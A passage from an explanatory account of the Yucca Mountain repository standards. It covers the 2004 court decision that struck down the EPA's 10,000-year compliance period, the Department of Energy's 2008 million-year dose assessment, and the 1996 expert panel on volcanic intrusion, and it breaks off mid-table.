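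For the time after 10,000 years, the rule required the department to calculate the peak dose within the period of geologic stability and publish it in the environmental impact statement, the federally required report on a project's effects. But under the rule, "no regulatory standard" applied to the result. A repository with a projected dose of 1 mrem a year until year 10,000 and 1,000 mrem in year 300,000 would have met the dose limit.

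The EPA had asked for comments on the period. The Department of Energy replied that a much longer one would be "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". Nevada urged the agency to cover the time of peak dose, as the Academy had recommended. The EPA kept to 10,000 years and gave five reasons:

1. It used 10,000 years in its programmes for other long-lived hazardous waste.
2. Its general standard for nuclear waste used 10,000 years, and the same kinds of waste ought to have the same rule.
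3. Many other countries used 10,000 years for underground disposal.
4. Regulation up to the time of peak dose might require a period that no country had ever put into practice, while a 10,000-year period would direct attention to things people can control, such as the repository's design.
5. Projections of human exposure over very long periods are highly uncertain. The EPA thought that the Academy might not have fully considered how natural changes in climate would affect the choice of the hypothetical person, or the range of conditions and behaviour in which people might live.

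The first three reasons and part of the fourth are about consistency with other programmes. Consistency has some value, since it would be odd to regulate equally dangerous materials quite differently, but it does not show that doses after 10,000 years matter less.

The argument about design is better, because regulators can require a better waste package but nobody can improve the mountain. But it also exposes a weakness in the 10,000-year period, because a repository in almost any rock will pass if its packages stay sealed that long.

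The EPA had already assumed present-day habits when estimating human exposure over the first 10,000 years, and it could make the same assumption for year 300,000. The assumption would be even less realistic then, but the EPA never meant it as a forecast.

The EPA's most serious objection was that a computer model may produce a figure for a very distant year that is not "meaningful and reliable enough" to justify a regulatory decision. On this point the EPA and the Academy disagreed about what the science could support, and the law required the EPA to write a standard consistent with the Academy's findings.

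### Standing to sue over a distant harm

Nevada, the Natural Resources Defense Council and six other environmental groups challenged the rule as too weak. On the day of the hearing, the groups said in Public Citizen's *Statement by the Plaintiffs in the Case Against the EPA’s Radiation Release* (2004) that the standards would not protect the health of future generations. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, also challenged the rule, but it wanted the court to remove the groundwater test. The D.C. Circuit combined these cases with others against the NRC and the Department of Energy and decided them on 9 July 2004.

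A federal court can hear a case only if the person suing has standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. This requirement looks hard to meet when the radiation may not arrive for thousands of years.

The environmental groups relied on a member, Ed Goedhart, who lived and worked in Amargosa Valley, 18 miles (29 km) from the mountain. He said that weak limits would allow waste to contaminate his community's groundwater. The EPA had written that the town's boundaries included the whole area where it expected the highest doses.

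The judges accepted that contamination might not reach the valley for thousands of years, but still found Goedhart's injury actual or imminent. He lived next to land where the government planned to bury 70,000 tonnes of radioactive waste, and they called this "a sufficient harm in and of itself". They cited an earlier case in which people living near a landfill could challenge a rule that would allegedly let hazardous waste into it.

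Because the injury was the burial of the waste, which could happen in Goedhart's lifetime, nobody had to argue that a dose in the year 300,000 was imminent. As a neighbour of the site, he could challenge the part of the rule that concerned what would happen long after his death, so the future people with the most at stake did not need a representative of their own.

The industry had standing because a separate groundwater test could complicate and delay the licence, and the utilities were paying to store their spent fuel while they waited.

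### Why the rule failed

In 2004, courts reviewed agencies' readings of statutes using the two-step test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. At the first step, judges asked whether Congress had clearly answered the precise question in dispute. If it had, they applied that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they went on to the second step and accepted any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have preferred another.

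At the first step, the court found the phrase "based upon and consistent with" ambiguous. It had held in earlier decisions that a rule can be "based on" something without resting on it alone, though an agency may not abandon or replace that basis. It had also held that "consistent with" requires compatibility rather than an exact match. Congress did not specify in its explanatory report how the EPA should use the Academy's study.

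The EPA argued that Congress had wanted a 10,000-year compliance period. The Act mentions 10,000 years in its question about human intrusion, and the First Circuit had already upheld that period in the general standard when Congress passed the Act. The judges disagreed, because Congress had told the EPA to follow the Academy in choosing the period. Congress's failure to name a different number therefore did not mean that it had approved the old one.

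That left the second step, where the test favoured the EPA, but the agency still lost. The Academy had recommended a standard tied to peak risk and had considered and rejected 10,000 years. The EPA then adopted 10,000 years, explaining that it did so "despite" the Academy's recommendation. The judges wrote that the EPA's reading could be permissible "only in a world where 'based upon' means 'in disregard of'". They compared it to a case in which officials had to set a fishing quota consistent with a conservation plan, and chose a quota with an 18% chance of meeting its target.

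The EPA offered three defences. First, it pointed to the Academy's remark about "policy aspects", which the court found far too weak to support a rule that contradicted the main recommendation. The Academy had acknowledged that the decision involved policy, without inviting the EPA to ignore the science. Second, the EPA cited the Academy's finding that nobody can predict human behaviour for more than a few centuries, but the Academy had rejected the 10,000-year limit despite that finding. Finally, the EPA's lawyers pointed out that the rule required the department to calculate the peak dose. The court regarded this as little more than a gesture, because the Academy had recommended compliance at the time of peak risk and the rule set no limit for that time.

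The court cancelled the standard only to the extent that it stopped at 10,000 years. The EPA could either write a new rule based upon and consistent with the Academy's advice or ask Congress for permission to depart from that advice. The judges added that it "might be a very different case" if the EPA had started with peak dose and then adjusted for policy concerns that the Academy had not considered. They did not say what adjustments they would accept. The EPA later took the first option and set a second limit that runs to one million years.

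### What the court did not decide

The court held that Congress had required the EPA to follow the Academy's advice, and that the EPA had not done so. It did not find that scientists can reliably predict a repository's behaviour for a million years. If the Academy had recommended 10,000 years, the same reasoning would have counted against a million-year standard.

Nevada had also argued that the 10,000-year period was arbitrary, with no rational basis. The judges did not decide that claim because the rule had already failed on another ground, so they never ruled on whether the EPA's doubts about the models were sound. In 1987 the First Circuit had upheld 10,000 years against a similar claim, largely out of deference to the agency's scientific judgment. The two decisions are compatible because no statute in the earlier case required the EPA to follow an outside body.

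The NRC had copied the 10,000-year period into its own licensing rules, for reasons that overlapped with the EPA's. It said that the waste is inherently most hazardous in that period, that 10,000 years is long enough to strain the barriers, and that other rules used the same number. It agreed that one could calculate how the barriers would perform for much longer, but it doubted predictions about people, because it expected major changes of climate and "even human evolution" over about a million years. The court did not assess these reasons either. It cancelled the NRC's period because the law required the Commission's rules to be consistent with the EPA's.

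### The challenges that failed

Nevada won only on the compliance period. Its other arguments still matter because the licensing case had to proceed under the rules the court left in place.

#### The 18 km boundary

Nevada argued that people might settle and grow food much closer to the mountain than 18 km, where the water would be more contaminated. The EPA replied that such people would probably receive less radiation than people at 18 km. The groundwater is about 100 metres down at 20 km from the repository and a few hundred metres down at 5 km. The EPA estimated that irrigation isn't worth the cost when the water is more than 300 feet (91 m) down. So someone at 5 km might drink from a well but wouldn't farm with it, whereas someone farther away would drink the water and eat crops grown with it. The Department of Energy projected a lower dose for the person at 5 km.

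The court accepted this because judges usually give agencies wide latitude over scientific data and over where to draw a line. But the argument depends on today's drilling and pumping costs lasting indefinitely. The judges called this assumption an "odd aspect" of the EPA's reasoning and noted that Nevada had not challenged it. The assumption follows the Academy's advice to use present conditions. But cheaper pumping would be enough to bring farms closer to the waste, so the boundary is less cautious than the EPA's other choices about the hypothetical person.

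Nevada also argued that the Safe Drinking Water Act required a smaller controlled area. In 1987 a court had struck down the general standard partly because of that law. This time the argument failed because Congress had said in section 801 that the EPA's new standards would be the only ones of their kind for Yucca Mountain.

#### The groundwater test

The Nuclear Energy Institute challenged the groundwater limit under the same requirement that had won the case for Nevada, that the rule be consistent with the Academy's advice. It argued that the limit was inconsistent with that advice because the Academy had not recommended one. The court disagreed because the Academy had not rejected one either. The Academy had rejected a 10,000-year period, but about a separate groundwater limit it had written only that "we make no such recommendation". The EPA was therefore free to add one.

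In 1999 the Academy's Board on Radioactive Waste Management had sharply criticised the proposed groundwater test in a letter to the EPA. The judges held that the letter did not bind the EPA, because Congress had required the EPA to follow the findings of the formal study, and the Academy could not add to those findings later through comments.

The industry made two other arguments from the wording of section 801. The first was that the Act authorised only limits on the dose to individuals, but the court read the broader phrase "public health and safety standards" as permitting other kinds of limit. The second was that the test regulated natural radiation, because some of its limits include it. The court answered that the department only had to take the natural level into account when working out how much the repository could add.

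#### Reliance on engineered barriers

Nevada argued that Congress had meant the rock to be the main barrier and the metal waste packages to supplement it. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act requires geology to supply the "primary criteria" for choosing a site, and the state said this would make little sense if the NRC could license a repository that depended mostly on its packages.

The court replied that this instruction applied to the Department of Energy when it selected a site. Congress had told the NRC to require "a system of multiple barriers", without ranking them. The judges thought the two duties complemented each other, because the department picks a site for its geology and the NRC then judges the whole design.

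The state also objected that the NRC had dropped its separate numerical tests for the packages, the other engineered barriers and the groundwater. Without them, no rule required any single barrier to provide a set amount of protection if the others failed. The NRC answered that performance assessment had improved over more than 15 years, and that the Academy and the Commission's own advisers had criticised the separate tests. The Academy's committee had warned that such tests might lead to a worse repository overall. The NRC also argued that estimates for a single barrier have many of the same uncertainties as estimates for the whole repository, so the tests had never been as independent as it had once hoped.

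The court found this explanation adequate, which is a low standard. An agency may change its policy if it gives a reasoned explanation, and the judges did not have to decide which approach was safer. The NRC's last point is fair for something like groundwater travel time, but less convincing for a package that only has to last 300 years.

#### "Reasonable expectation"

Nevada's last challenge concerned the standard of proof. For reactors and other facilities, the NRC requires "reasonable assurance" that the public will be safe, a phrase the Supreme Court approved in 1961. For the period after the repository closes, the NRC had instead adopted the EPA's phrase, "reasonable expectation". Nevada called the new phrase vague and lax, and argued that the NRC had no good reason to abandon the old one.

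The NRC's lawyers wrote in their brief that there was "no consequential difference" between the phrases, and confirmed at the hearing that they meant the same thing. Nevada welcomed the concession, and the court never ruled on the question.

This did not hurt the state and may have helped it. If the two phrases mean the same thing, the EPA had gained nothing in 1985 by avoiding "reasonable assurance", and Nevada could hold the NRC to that reading when the licence application came. But neither phrase specifies a number, and the agreement did not specify how much confidence a million-year projection should inspire or how the NRC could tell when an applicant had supplied enough.

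Two smaller disputes ended without a ruling on the merits. When the NRC issued its licensing rules, it announced that nobody could contest the department's peak-dose figures at the licensing hearing. During the case it dropped that position and agreed that opponents could challenge the figures if they had substantial new information. Nevada also complained that the NRC's rules would allow construction to start without a finding that the repository met the EPA's standard, but it had lost the right to argue this in court by not raising it with the NRC first.

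### The end of Chevron deference

In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's reading, but they no longer accept it merely because the statute is ambiguous and the reading is reasonable.

This hardly weakens the ruling on the compliance period, because the EPA lost under a test that favoured it. A court today would have to decide the best reading of "based upon and consistent with", not just whether the EPA's reading was reasonable. It could still find that Congress had given the agency some discretion, since under *Loper Bright* judges must respect discretion that a statute confers. But it is hard to think of a reading that would allow the EPA to adopt the one period the Academy had named and rejected.

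The agencies' victories look less secure. The court upheld the NRC's view of multiple barriers as a permissible reading, without saying it was the best one. Nevada would have a better chance on that question if it were new today. However, the Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that earlier decisions do not lose their force as precedent just because they relied on *Chevron*. The ruling also left in place the separate deference that judges give to an agency's handling of scientific evidence, which protected the 18 km boundary.

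## How the Department of Energy calculated doses up to a million years ahead

The Department of Energy filed its million-year calculation with the licence application in June 2008, when the EPA's new standard was still a draft. The draft capped the median projected dose after 10,000 years at 350 mrem a year, so the department compared its results with that figure. The final rule, issued later in 2008, caps the mean dose at 100 mrem a year.

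The department called the calculation the Total System Performance Assessment. Its *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in the application, explains the method. *Total System Performance Assessment Model/Analysis for the License Application* (2008), which Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory, wrote for the department, gives a fuller technical account. The department's web page *Total System Performance Assessment* says that it developed "hundreds of computer models" of processes at the site. The department ran many of the most detailed models in advance and stored their results in tables. A simulation program called GoldSim then linked the models and tables, so that the output of one model became the input of the next.

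### From rain to a dose

GoldSim followed the 11,629 waste packages in groups rather than individually. The department divided the repository into five zones by how much water passes through the rock, and within each zone it separated packages under dripping water from dry ones. It also separated the 8,213 packages of commercial spent fuel from the 3,416 "codisposal" packages, which hold the department's own spent fuel and waste in glass. That gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 groups, and the packages in a group share the same surroundings.

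The first models estimate how much water moves through the mountain, and how fast, at each place and time. Their inputs are rain and snow, the soil, and the properties of the rock. For the first 10,000 years, the department used today's climate, then a monsoon climate, then a transition towards a glacial one. For later times, the NRC's draft rule prescribed a range of rates at which water would percolate deep into the mountain, so the department didn't have to forecast rainfall.

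A seepage model estimates how much of that flow drips into the tunnels. While the tunnels stand, about 40% of the packages lie where water seeps in, and after the tunnels collapse about 69% do. The waste also heats the rock. Another set of models uses this heat and the moving water to estimate the temperature, humidity and water chemistry around each group of packages.

Those conditions are inputs to the corrosion models, which estimate how many drip shields and packages have failed by each year and how large the openings are. The drip shield's titanium plates are 15 mm thick and should last about 300,000 years if corrosion is the only cause of damage. The department was 90% confident that they would last between 280,000 and 312,000 years. As a simplification, the calculation treats every shield in the repository as corroding through at the same time.

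A package can crack where its metal is under stress, mainly at the lid welds. The department assumed that no water flows through such cracks, so radioactive material could escape only by diffusing through thin films of moisture. General corrosion thins the whole shell and eventually opens patches, through which flowing water can carry material away. With corrosion alone, the department put the chance of any package failing in the first 170,000 years at 5%. After a million years, it expected about 57% of packages to have cracked and about 9% to have open patches.

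Once a package is open, the next model uses the chemistry of the water inside to estimate how fast the fuel or glass breaks down and how much of each element dissolves. Technetium and iodine dissolve readily and escape soon after the first crack appears. Plutonium and neptunium dissolve poorly and stick to the corroded steel inside the package, so they leak out slowly for as long as it stays open. Some plutonium also travels on colloids, particles small enough to stay suspended in water. The model calculates how much of each element leaves the tunnels each year.

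The rock models track those amounts down to the water table and then about 18 km south. Material moves quickly along fractures and slowly where it diffuses into the pores of the rock. Minerals in the rock hold back plutonium and neptunium but not technetium or iodine. The calculation subtracts what decays on the way and adds what the decay produces. Radium-226, for example, has a half-life of only 1,600 years, but longer-lived uranium and thorium keep producing it. The models then give the amount of each element that reaches the boundary each year.

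The last step converts these amounts into a dose. The department divided the amount of each element arriving in a year by 3,000 acre-feet (about 3.7 million cubic metres), the annual water demand set in the NRC's rule, to get the average concentration in the well water. A community that pumped half as much would therefore receive twice the dose. The hypothetical person drinks two litres of the water a day. For each element, the department worked out a conversion factor that covers drinking, eating and breathing. It multiplied each element's concentration by its factor and added the results to get the total dose.

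### Four kinds of future

Besides corrosion, the department had to include disruptive events, except those that were too improbable or would hardly affect the dose. It sorted the possible futures into four scenario classes by the type of event they contain.

In the *nominal* class, only corrosion and the other gradual processes occur. In the *early failure* class, inspectors miss a flawed weld or a badly heat-treated part, and the department treated the defective package or drip shield as giving no protection from the day the repository closes. The *seismic* class covers earthquakes, which can shake the packages or shear them where a fault crosses a tunnel. In the *igneous* class, molten rock rises through a crack in the Earth's crust and enters the tunnels. The department assumed that it would destroy every package and every drip shield. In about 8% of these events, molten rock also passes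 through the waste and erupts at the surface, scattering some of the waste with the ash. That waste reaches people through the air and the soil instead of the groundwater.

The department gives average probabilities for most of these events. The two probabilities for fault movement follow from its estimate of one damaging movement in four million years.

| Event | Chance within 10,000 years | Chance within 1 million years |
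|---|---|---|
| One or more packages defective from the start | 44% | 44% |
| One or more drip shields defective from the start | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Shaking strong enough that it might cause damage | 99% | practically certain |
| Fault movement that damages packages | 0.25% | 22% |
| Molten rock enters the tunnels | 0.017% | 1.7% |
| Eruption carries waste to the surface | 0.0014% | 0.14% |
| None of these | 0.55% | practically none |

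The chances add up to more than 100% because one future can contain several events. The repository has less than one chance in 100 of staying undisturbed for even 10,000 years.

The department expected about four potentially damaging earthquakes in 10,000 years and about 430 in a million, but most would do no harm. It estimated a 7% chance that shaking would damage codisposal packages in the first 10,000 years, and a chance of about one in 19,000 for commercial packages, which contain a strong inner canister.

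The department calculated the total dose by adding the doses from the different types of event as if each happened on its own. This generally overstates the dose. For example, an earthquake cannot damage packages that molten rock has already destroyed, but the calculation counts the doses from both.

Corrosion and earthquakes are an exception. Corrosion thins a package and makes it easier to break, so the two together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The department modelled them jointly for the period after 10,000 years. One unexpected result in the joint model is that later earthquakes do less harm to a package once its drip shield has collapsed, because rubble from the tunnel roof surrounds the package and holds it in place.

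### Chance and missing knowledge

The department separated two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, as with the year of the next strong earthquake, which geologists cannot find out however long they study the site. Epistemic uncertainty is about quantities with a definite value that more experiments could measure more precisely, such as the rate at which the nickel alloy corrodes at a given temperature. The EPA's 1985 guidance had let applicants combine both in a single curve.

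Let *a* stand for one possible history of chance events and *e* for one possible set of values for the unknown quantities. The linked models give a dose D(*t* | *a*, *e*) for each year *t*. Averaging over all the histories, weighted by their probability, gives the expected annual dose for that set of values:

D(*t* | *e*) = ∫ D(*t* | *a*, *e*) p(*a* | *e*) d*a*.

A second average, over the unknown quantities, gives the mean annual dose, which the rule compares with the limit:

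D(*t*) = ∫ D(*t* | *e*) p(*e*) d*e*.

The probability of a history depends on *e* because the frequency of some events, such as volcanic ones, is itself uncertain.

Nobody can solve these integrals exactly, so the department estimated them with one loop of calculations inside another:

1. It drew 300 sets of values for the unknown quantities, of which there were 392 according to Rechard, in *Changes in Dose Performance Measures as Modeling Progressed*. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each quantity into 300 equally probable slices and takes one value from each slice. The sample is then sure to include values near both ends of every range.
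2. For each set, it calculated the dose under a selection of histories. For earthquakes in the first 10,000 years, it combined six possible dates with five possible amounts of damage, which gave 30 dose curves, and integrated between them. Over a million years hundreds of earthquakes can strike and the damage accumulates, so it drew 30 histories at random instead.
3. It averaged over the histories to get one expected dose curve for each set of values.
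4. It did the same for each type of event and added up the curves that belonged to the same set.

For earthquakes over a million years, the department calculated 300 × 30 = 9,000 separate dose histories. It ended up with 300 curves of total dose. For each year, it took the mean, the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of these curves, so 270 of the 300 lie between the two percentiles. To check that the samples were large enough, it repeated the calculation with new samples, and in some cases larger ones, and reported that the results were stable. This rules out bad luck in the sampling, but not a mistake in one of the models, which would recur in every sample.

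The spread of the 300 curves, and therefore the percentile curves, also leaves out an important uncertainty about how often shaking of a given strength occurs at the mountain. Specialists disagreed about this, and the department used only the average of their estimates. It called this cautious because the average was typically higher than at least 80% of the individual estimates. Helton and Sallaberry (2011), in *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment*, later found that the same method could have included the disagreement.

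### How a rare disaster enters the mean

For example, an event might have a one in 100 million chance of happening each year and, once it happens, give the hypothetical person 1,000 mrem every year. By year 10,000, the chance that it has happened is 10,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or one in 10,000. Its contribution to the mean dose in that year is 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 mrem, less than a hundredth of the 15 mrem limit. By year one million, the chance has risen to about one in 100 and the contribution has risen to about 10 mrem.

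The result depends on how long the dose lasts as well as on its size. If contamination reached the well for only 100 years after the event, the person in year 10,000 would be exposed only if the event had happened in the previous century. The chance of that would be one in a million, so the contribution would fall to 0.001 mrem.

For molten rock entering the tunnels, the department did the same sum continuously:

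D(*t* | *e*) = λ ∫ D(*t* | *s*, *e*) d*s*, with *s* running from 0 to *t*.

Here λ is the chance of the event in any one year, and D(*t* | *s*, *e*) is the dose in year *t* if the event happens in year *s*. The dose depends on *s* because contamination takes time to arrive after the event, and because much of the radioactivity has already decayed if the event happens late.

### The results

The calculated doses were far below the limits. The first two results below come from the application. The third comes from Rechard and is the one to compare with the final rule.

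| Period | Measure | Highest annual dose (mrem) | Limit (mrem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | Mean | 0.24 | 15 |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | Median | 0.96 | 350 (draft rule) |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | Mean | 2.0 | 100 (final rule) |

The mean for the later period is about twice the median because a few of the 300 curves are much higher than the rest. At the peak of the mean curve, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.1 and 8.3 mrem, so even the 95th percentile is less than a tenth of the final limit.

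If corrosion alone is considered, the calculated dose is zero for the first 10,000 years. The mean dose later peaks at about 0.5 mrem, around year 730,000. The dose curves jump at years 200,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 because the corrosion program recalculates crack growth at those dates, which makes several packages fail at once in the calculation. No particular event in the mountain causes these jumps.

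Nearly all the dose in the first 10,000 years comes from disasters. In year 10,000, when the mean dose for this period is highest, earthquake shaking accounts for about 71% of it and molten rock in the tunnels for about 27%. The earthquake dose comes entirely from the weaker codisposal packages. By year one million the two contributions are about equal, although the earthquake share then also includes the effects of ordinary corrosion. Defective packages, fault movements and eruptions add about 1% or less for most of the million years, because each affects few packages and an eruption is also very improbable.

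The isotopes that contribute most to the dose change over time. Technetium-99 supplies about half of the highest dose in the first 10,000 years, because it dissolves easily and the rock doesn't hold it back. Carbon-14 comes second. Much of it could escape as gas, which had caused trouble under the 1985 standard, but the department simplified the calculation by treating it as dissolved in the groundwater, like technetium. Plutonium-239 gives the largest dose from about year 20,000. After about year 200,000 most of it has decayed, and plutonium-242, with a half-life of 375,000 years, gives the largest dose instead. In year one million, plutonium-242 and neptunium-237 together provide about half of the dose. Most of the plutonium dose comes from futures in which molten rock has destroyed the packages and water flows freely over the waste.

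The nickel alloy in the waste packages accounts for much of the uncertainty. In the first 200,000 years, damage to the packages depends strongly on how much stress the alloy can bear before it starts to crack. Later, the effect of temperature on the alloy's corrosion rate becomes important.

The mean dose was still rising when the calculation stopped at year one million. With the 2008 waste packages, the greatest risk may therefore come even after the new compliance period ends.

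### How the answer changed between 1995 and 2008

The department had done the calculation several times before. Rechard, who works at Sandia, compared the results:

| Assessment | Highest mean dose (mrem a year) | Year in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 490 | 290,000 |
| 1998, for Congress | about 40 | 750,000 |
| 2000, for the decision to recommend the site | 490 | 270,000 |
| 2002, for the environmental impact statement | 150 | 480,000 |
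| 2008, for the licence application | 2.0 | 1,000,000 |

The figures are not strictly comparable. The 1995 dose applies to someone only 5 km from the repository, and it comes from a single run with average values for the unknown quantities. The 1995 and 1998 totals also leave out earthquakes and volcanoes. The 1998 figure is approximate, because Rechard read it from a graph.

Some of the changes came from better information. In 1995 the department relied mostly on boreholes drilled from the surface. By 1998 it was getting data from underground, and it replaced its simple picture of water in the rock with a three-dimensional model of flow through both fractures and pores. It also added a seepage model calibrated against experiments and moved the hypothetical wells to 20 km from the repository.

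The increase in 2000 was partly deliberate, because where the modellers were unsure, they chose assumptions that would overstate the dose, such as an upper bound on how much neptunium can dissolve. Rechard attributes this to the traditions of reactor safety and to the NRC's draft rule, whose standard was "reasonable assurance". But so many pessimistic assumptions made the results hard to interpret, so the department redid the work in 2001 with more realistic ones. It lowered its estimates of the nickel alloy's corrosion rate and neptunium's solubility, and by 2002 the peak dose had fallen to 150 mrem.

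In November 2001 the NRC adopted "reasonable expectation" instead, which Rechard takes to mean that the NRC wanted realistic analysis. If he is right, the modelers saw a practical difference between two phrases that the NRC's lawyers later treated as equivalent.

Between 2002 and 2008 the calculated peak dose fell by a factor of 75, even though the department's calculations now included earthquake damage to the packages. Rechard credits changes to the design of the packages and to the way the department modelled them, including the inner canister that protects commercial fuel from shaking. The 2008 model also made the corrosion rate depend on temperature, which the 2000 model had not done, so the packages corroded more slowly once the repository had cooled. It is unclear how much each change contributed.

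The 2008 assessment gave a 90% range of 0.1 to 8.3 mrem, and every earlier result in the table is well outside it. The fall in the results isn't itself a sign of a mistake, because better packages should lower the dose, and some earlier results were for a different design or were deliberately pessimistic. But the range covers only uncertainty about the inputs to one set of models. It doesn't cover the chance that the next team of modellers would choose different models, and such changes had moved the result a great deal in the past.

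When the department recommended the site in 2002, no dose limit applied after 10,000 years. A mean dose of 150 mrem would have exceeded the limit the EPA set in 2008.

The department also ran a version of the 2008 assessment with fewer pessimistic assumptions. The peak dose fell from 2.0 to 1.1 mrem, and all of the remaining 1.1 mrem came from molten rock entering the tunnels.

### Whether averaging hides risk

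The rule limits the peak of the mean curve, which can be low even if every possible future includes a high dose. Suppose ten histories are equally likely, and in each the hypothetical person receives 100 mrem a year during a different tenth of the million years and nothing the rest of the time. In any year, only one history includes a dose, so the mean is always 10 mrem a year. The repository would meet even a 15 mrem limit, although someone is certain to receive 100 mrem a year at some point.

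Now suppose the scientists know less about the timing and must consider 20 equally likely histories, each with a different period. The mean drops to 5 mrem. The result looks better although the repository is no safer, so an applicant has little reason to find out more about the timing. Specialists call this effect risk dilution.

One way to detect it is to find the highest dose in each history, then average those peaks. In the example, this gives 100 mrem. Rechard did this for the 300 curves of the 2008 assessment, whose peaks fall anywhere between year 3,250 and year one million. The average of the peaks is 3.8 mrem, about twice the 2.0 mrem that counts under the rule. The rule's averaging did hide some of the peak dose, but 3.8 mrem is still far below the limit of 100 mrem.

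This comparison deals only with missing knowledge. Each of the 300 curves is already an average over chance events, so the curves don't show how high the dose would be in a future with a volcano. The department's figures allow a rough estimate. In year 10,000, molten rock contributes about 27% of 0.24 mrem, or 0.065 mrem. The chance that it has entered the tunnels by then is 0.00017. Dividing the dose by this chance gives about 380 mrem a year for a person living after such an event, 25 times the limit and slightly more than natural background. The same calculation for earthquakes that damage packages gives only about 2.4 mrem. So the repository would probably meet the limit after a damaging earthquake but not after an intrusion of molten rock, and it passes because such an intrusion is so unlikely.

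The regulators' rules contain an answer to the objection. They require the department to weight doses by their probability, so the mean measures the risk to someone alive in a particular year. In the example with ten histories, a person living in year 300,000 has one chance in ten of receiving 100 mrem a year. If the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, as the EPA assumes, that is as dangerous as receiving 10 mrem a year for certain. Nobody lives through all ten periods, so the mean correctly describes the risk to each person. The NRC also defines "reasonable expectation" as looking at the full range of reasonable values, rather than only at extreme ones.

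As a safeguard, the NRC's review guidance also calls for the applicant to show the 5th and 95th percentiles, not just the mean. In the example, the 95th percentile would be 100 mrem in every year, and a reviewer would notice. But the safeguard fails if the timing is uncertain enough. If 30 histories peak in 30 different periods, fewer than 5% give a dose in any one year, and the 95th percentile is zero. The percentiles also don't reveal a volcano in the department's results, because the department averaged over chance events before it calculated them.

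The answer is convincing about the risk to an individual, but it doesn't change the applicant's incentive. The EPA could have removed the incentive by limiting the distribution of peak doses, whenever they occur, much as it had limited the distribution of total releases in 1985. Rechard thinks a curve of this distribution would be useful alongside the mean. He also points out that calculated peaks depend somewhat on technical choices, such as the time steps and the number of samples, and that the curve would not show when the peaks occur.

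Whichever measure the regulators use, the result depends heavily on the probability of an intrusion. The department put this at 1.7 chances in 100 million a year, based on the judgment of a panel of specialists that met in 1995. The NRC's rule lets an applicant ignore events with less than one chance in 100 million a year. If the panel's estimate had been about half as large, the department could have left volcanoes out of the calculation, which would have removed about half of the mean dose in year one million.

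## Expert judgment where measurements ran out

The department relied on a panel to estimate the probability that molten rock would enter the repository because the geological evidence alone could not determine it. Investigators have found no intrusion of molten rock where the tunnels would lie, and the rock there is more than ten million years old. This is good evidence against a high rate. If molten rock had entered that area once in a million years on average, it would have done so about ten times, and the chance of finding no trace would be about one in 22,000. But the chance of finding no trace is 84% at the rate the department used, 17 chances in a billion a year, and 94% at a third of that rate. The evidence therefore fits both rates, although the first is above the NRC's cut-off of 10 chances in a billion a year and the second is below it.

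Geologists also studied the surrounding desert, where small volcanoes have erupted in three episodes within 50 km of the mountain over about the past two million years. The youngest, Lathrop Wells, erupted about 80,000 years ago some 20 km south of the site (Hinze, Marsh and colleagues, *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain*, 2008). To estimate a probability from so few eruptions, someone has to decide how far back to count, which volcanoes belong together, and whether new ones will appear among the old. William Hinze, a geophysicist on a panel that advised the NRC, said in the Las Vegas Sun's *Panel reiterates chances slim of volcano affecting Yucca* (2005) that volcanic activity there had no clearly defined long-term predictors.

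### How the 1996 panel worked

The department hired Geomatrix Consultants, a San Francisco firm, to run an expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining specialists' probability estimates. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes the work, which took about 18 months.

The organisers asked 22 earth scientists for nominations and considered more than 70 names. They invited 17 people, chosen for a mix of specialities and employers, and ten accepted. Four declined because they had no time and three because of possible conflicts of interest. Those three included scientists from the University of Nevada and from the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, which does research for the NRC. Bruce Crowe of Los Alamos National Laboratory joined, although his laboratory had carried out the department's volcanic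 studies.

The panel then worked through five stages:

1. *Shared data.* All ten experts received the same maps, dates and papers, and could ask for anything else the project had collected. At the first workshop they agreed on which questions mattered most and what data they needed.
2. *Competing models.* At two more workshops, outside scientists presented their own methods and findings. They included Chih-Hsiang Ho and Eugene Smith of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. The panel members had to weigh these views rather than champion one. They also made two field trips to look at the volcanoes.
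3. *Training.* A decision analyst spent half a day teaching them to express uncertainty as probabilities and to notice common biases, such as staying too close to the first number that comes to mind.
4. *Interviews.* Each expert spent two days with the Geomatrix team. He drew maps of where volcanoes might form, proposed alternative assumptions and gave each one a weight.
5. *Feedback.* Geomatrix calculated preliminary results and showed the experts which of their assumptions affected the answer most. They challenged one another at a fourth workshop and revised their estimates, and each signed a written account of his reasoning.

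Nobody asked the experts simply to name a probability for the repository. Geomatrix calculated it from their answers to smaller questions. It divided the region into squares 1 km across and used the formula

F = λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + … + λₙPₙ,

where F is the yearly frequency with which molten rock reaches the repository, each λ is the number of volcanic events expected in one square per year, and each P is the chance that an event there would reach the tunnels. P can be well above zero several kilometres away, because molten rock rises in long vertical sheets, called dikes. If a square had one event per 100 million years and each event had one chance in ten of reaching the tunnels, it would add one chance in a billion a year.

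Most experts gave several possible values for λ and P and weighted them. For example, an expert might give 60% weight to counting only the eruptions of the past million years, and 70% to one map of future volcanoes. That combination would have a weight of 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. Geomatrix calculated F for every combination an expert allowed, which produced a probability distribution over F for each expert.

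### What the panel concluded

The results chapter of *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* lists a mean and a 90% range for each expert. The figures below are chances in a billion per year, so the cut-off is 10.

| Expert | Employer | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendell Duffield | US Geological Survey | 1.6 | 0.09 to 4.3 |
| Alexander McBirney | University of Oregon (retired) | 4.3 | 0.7 to 18 |
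| George Walker | University of Hawaii | 5.8 | 1.0 to 15 |
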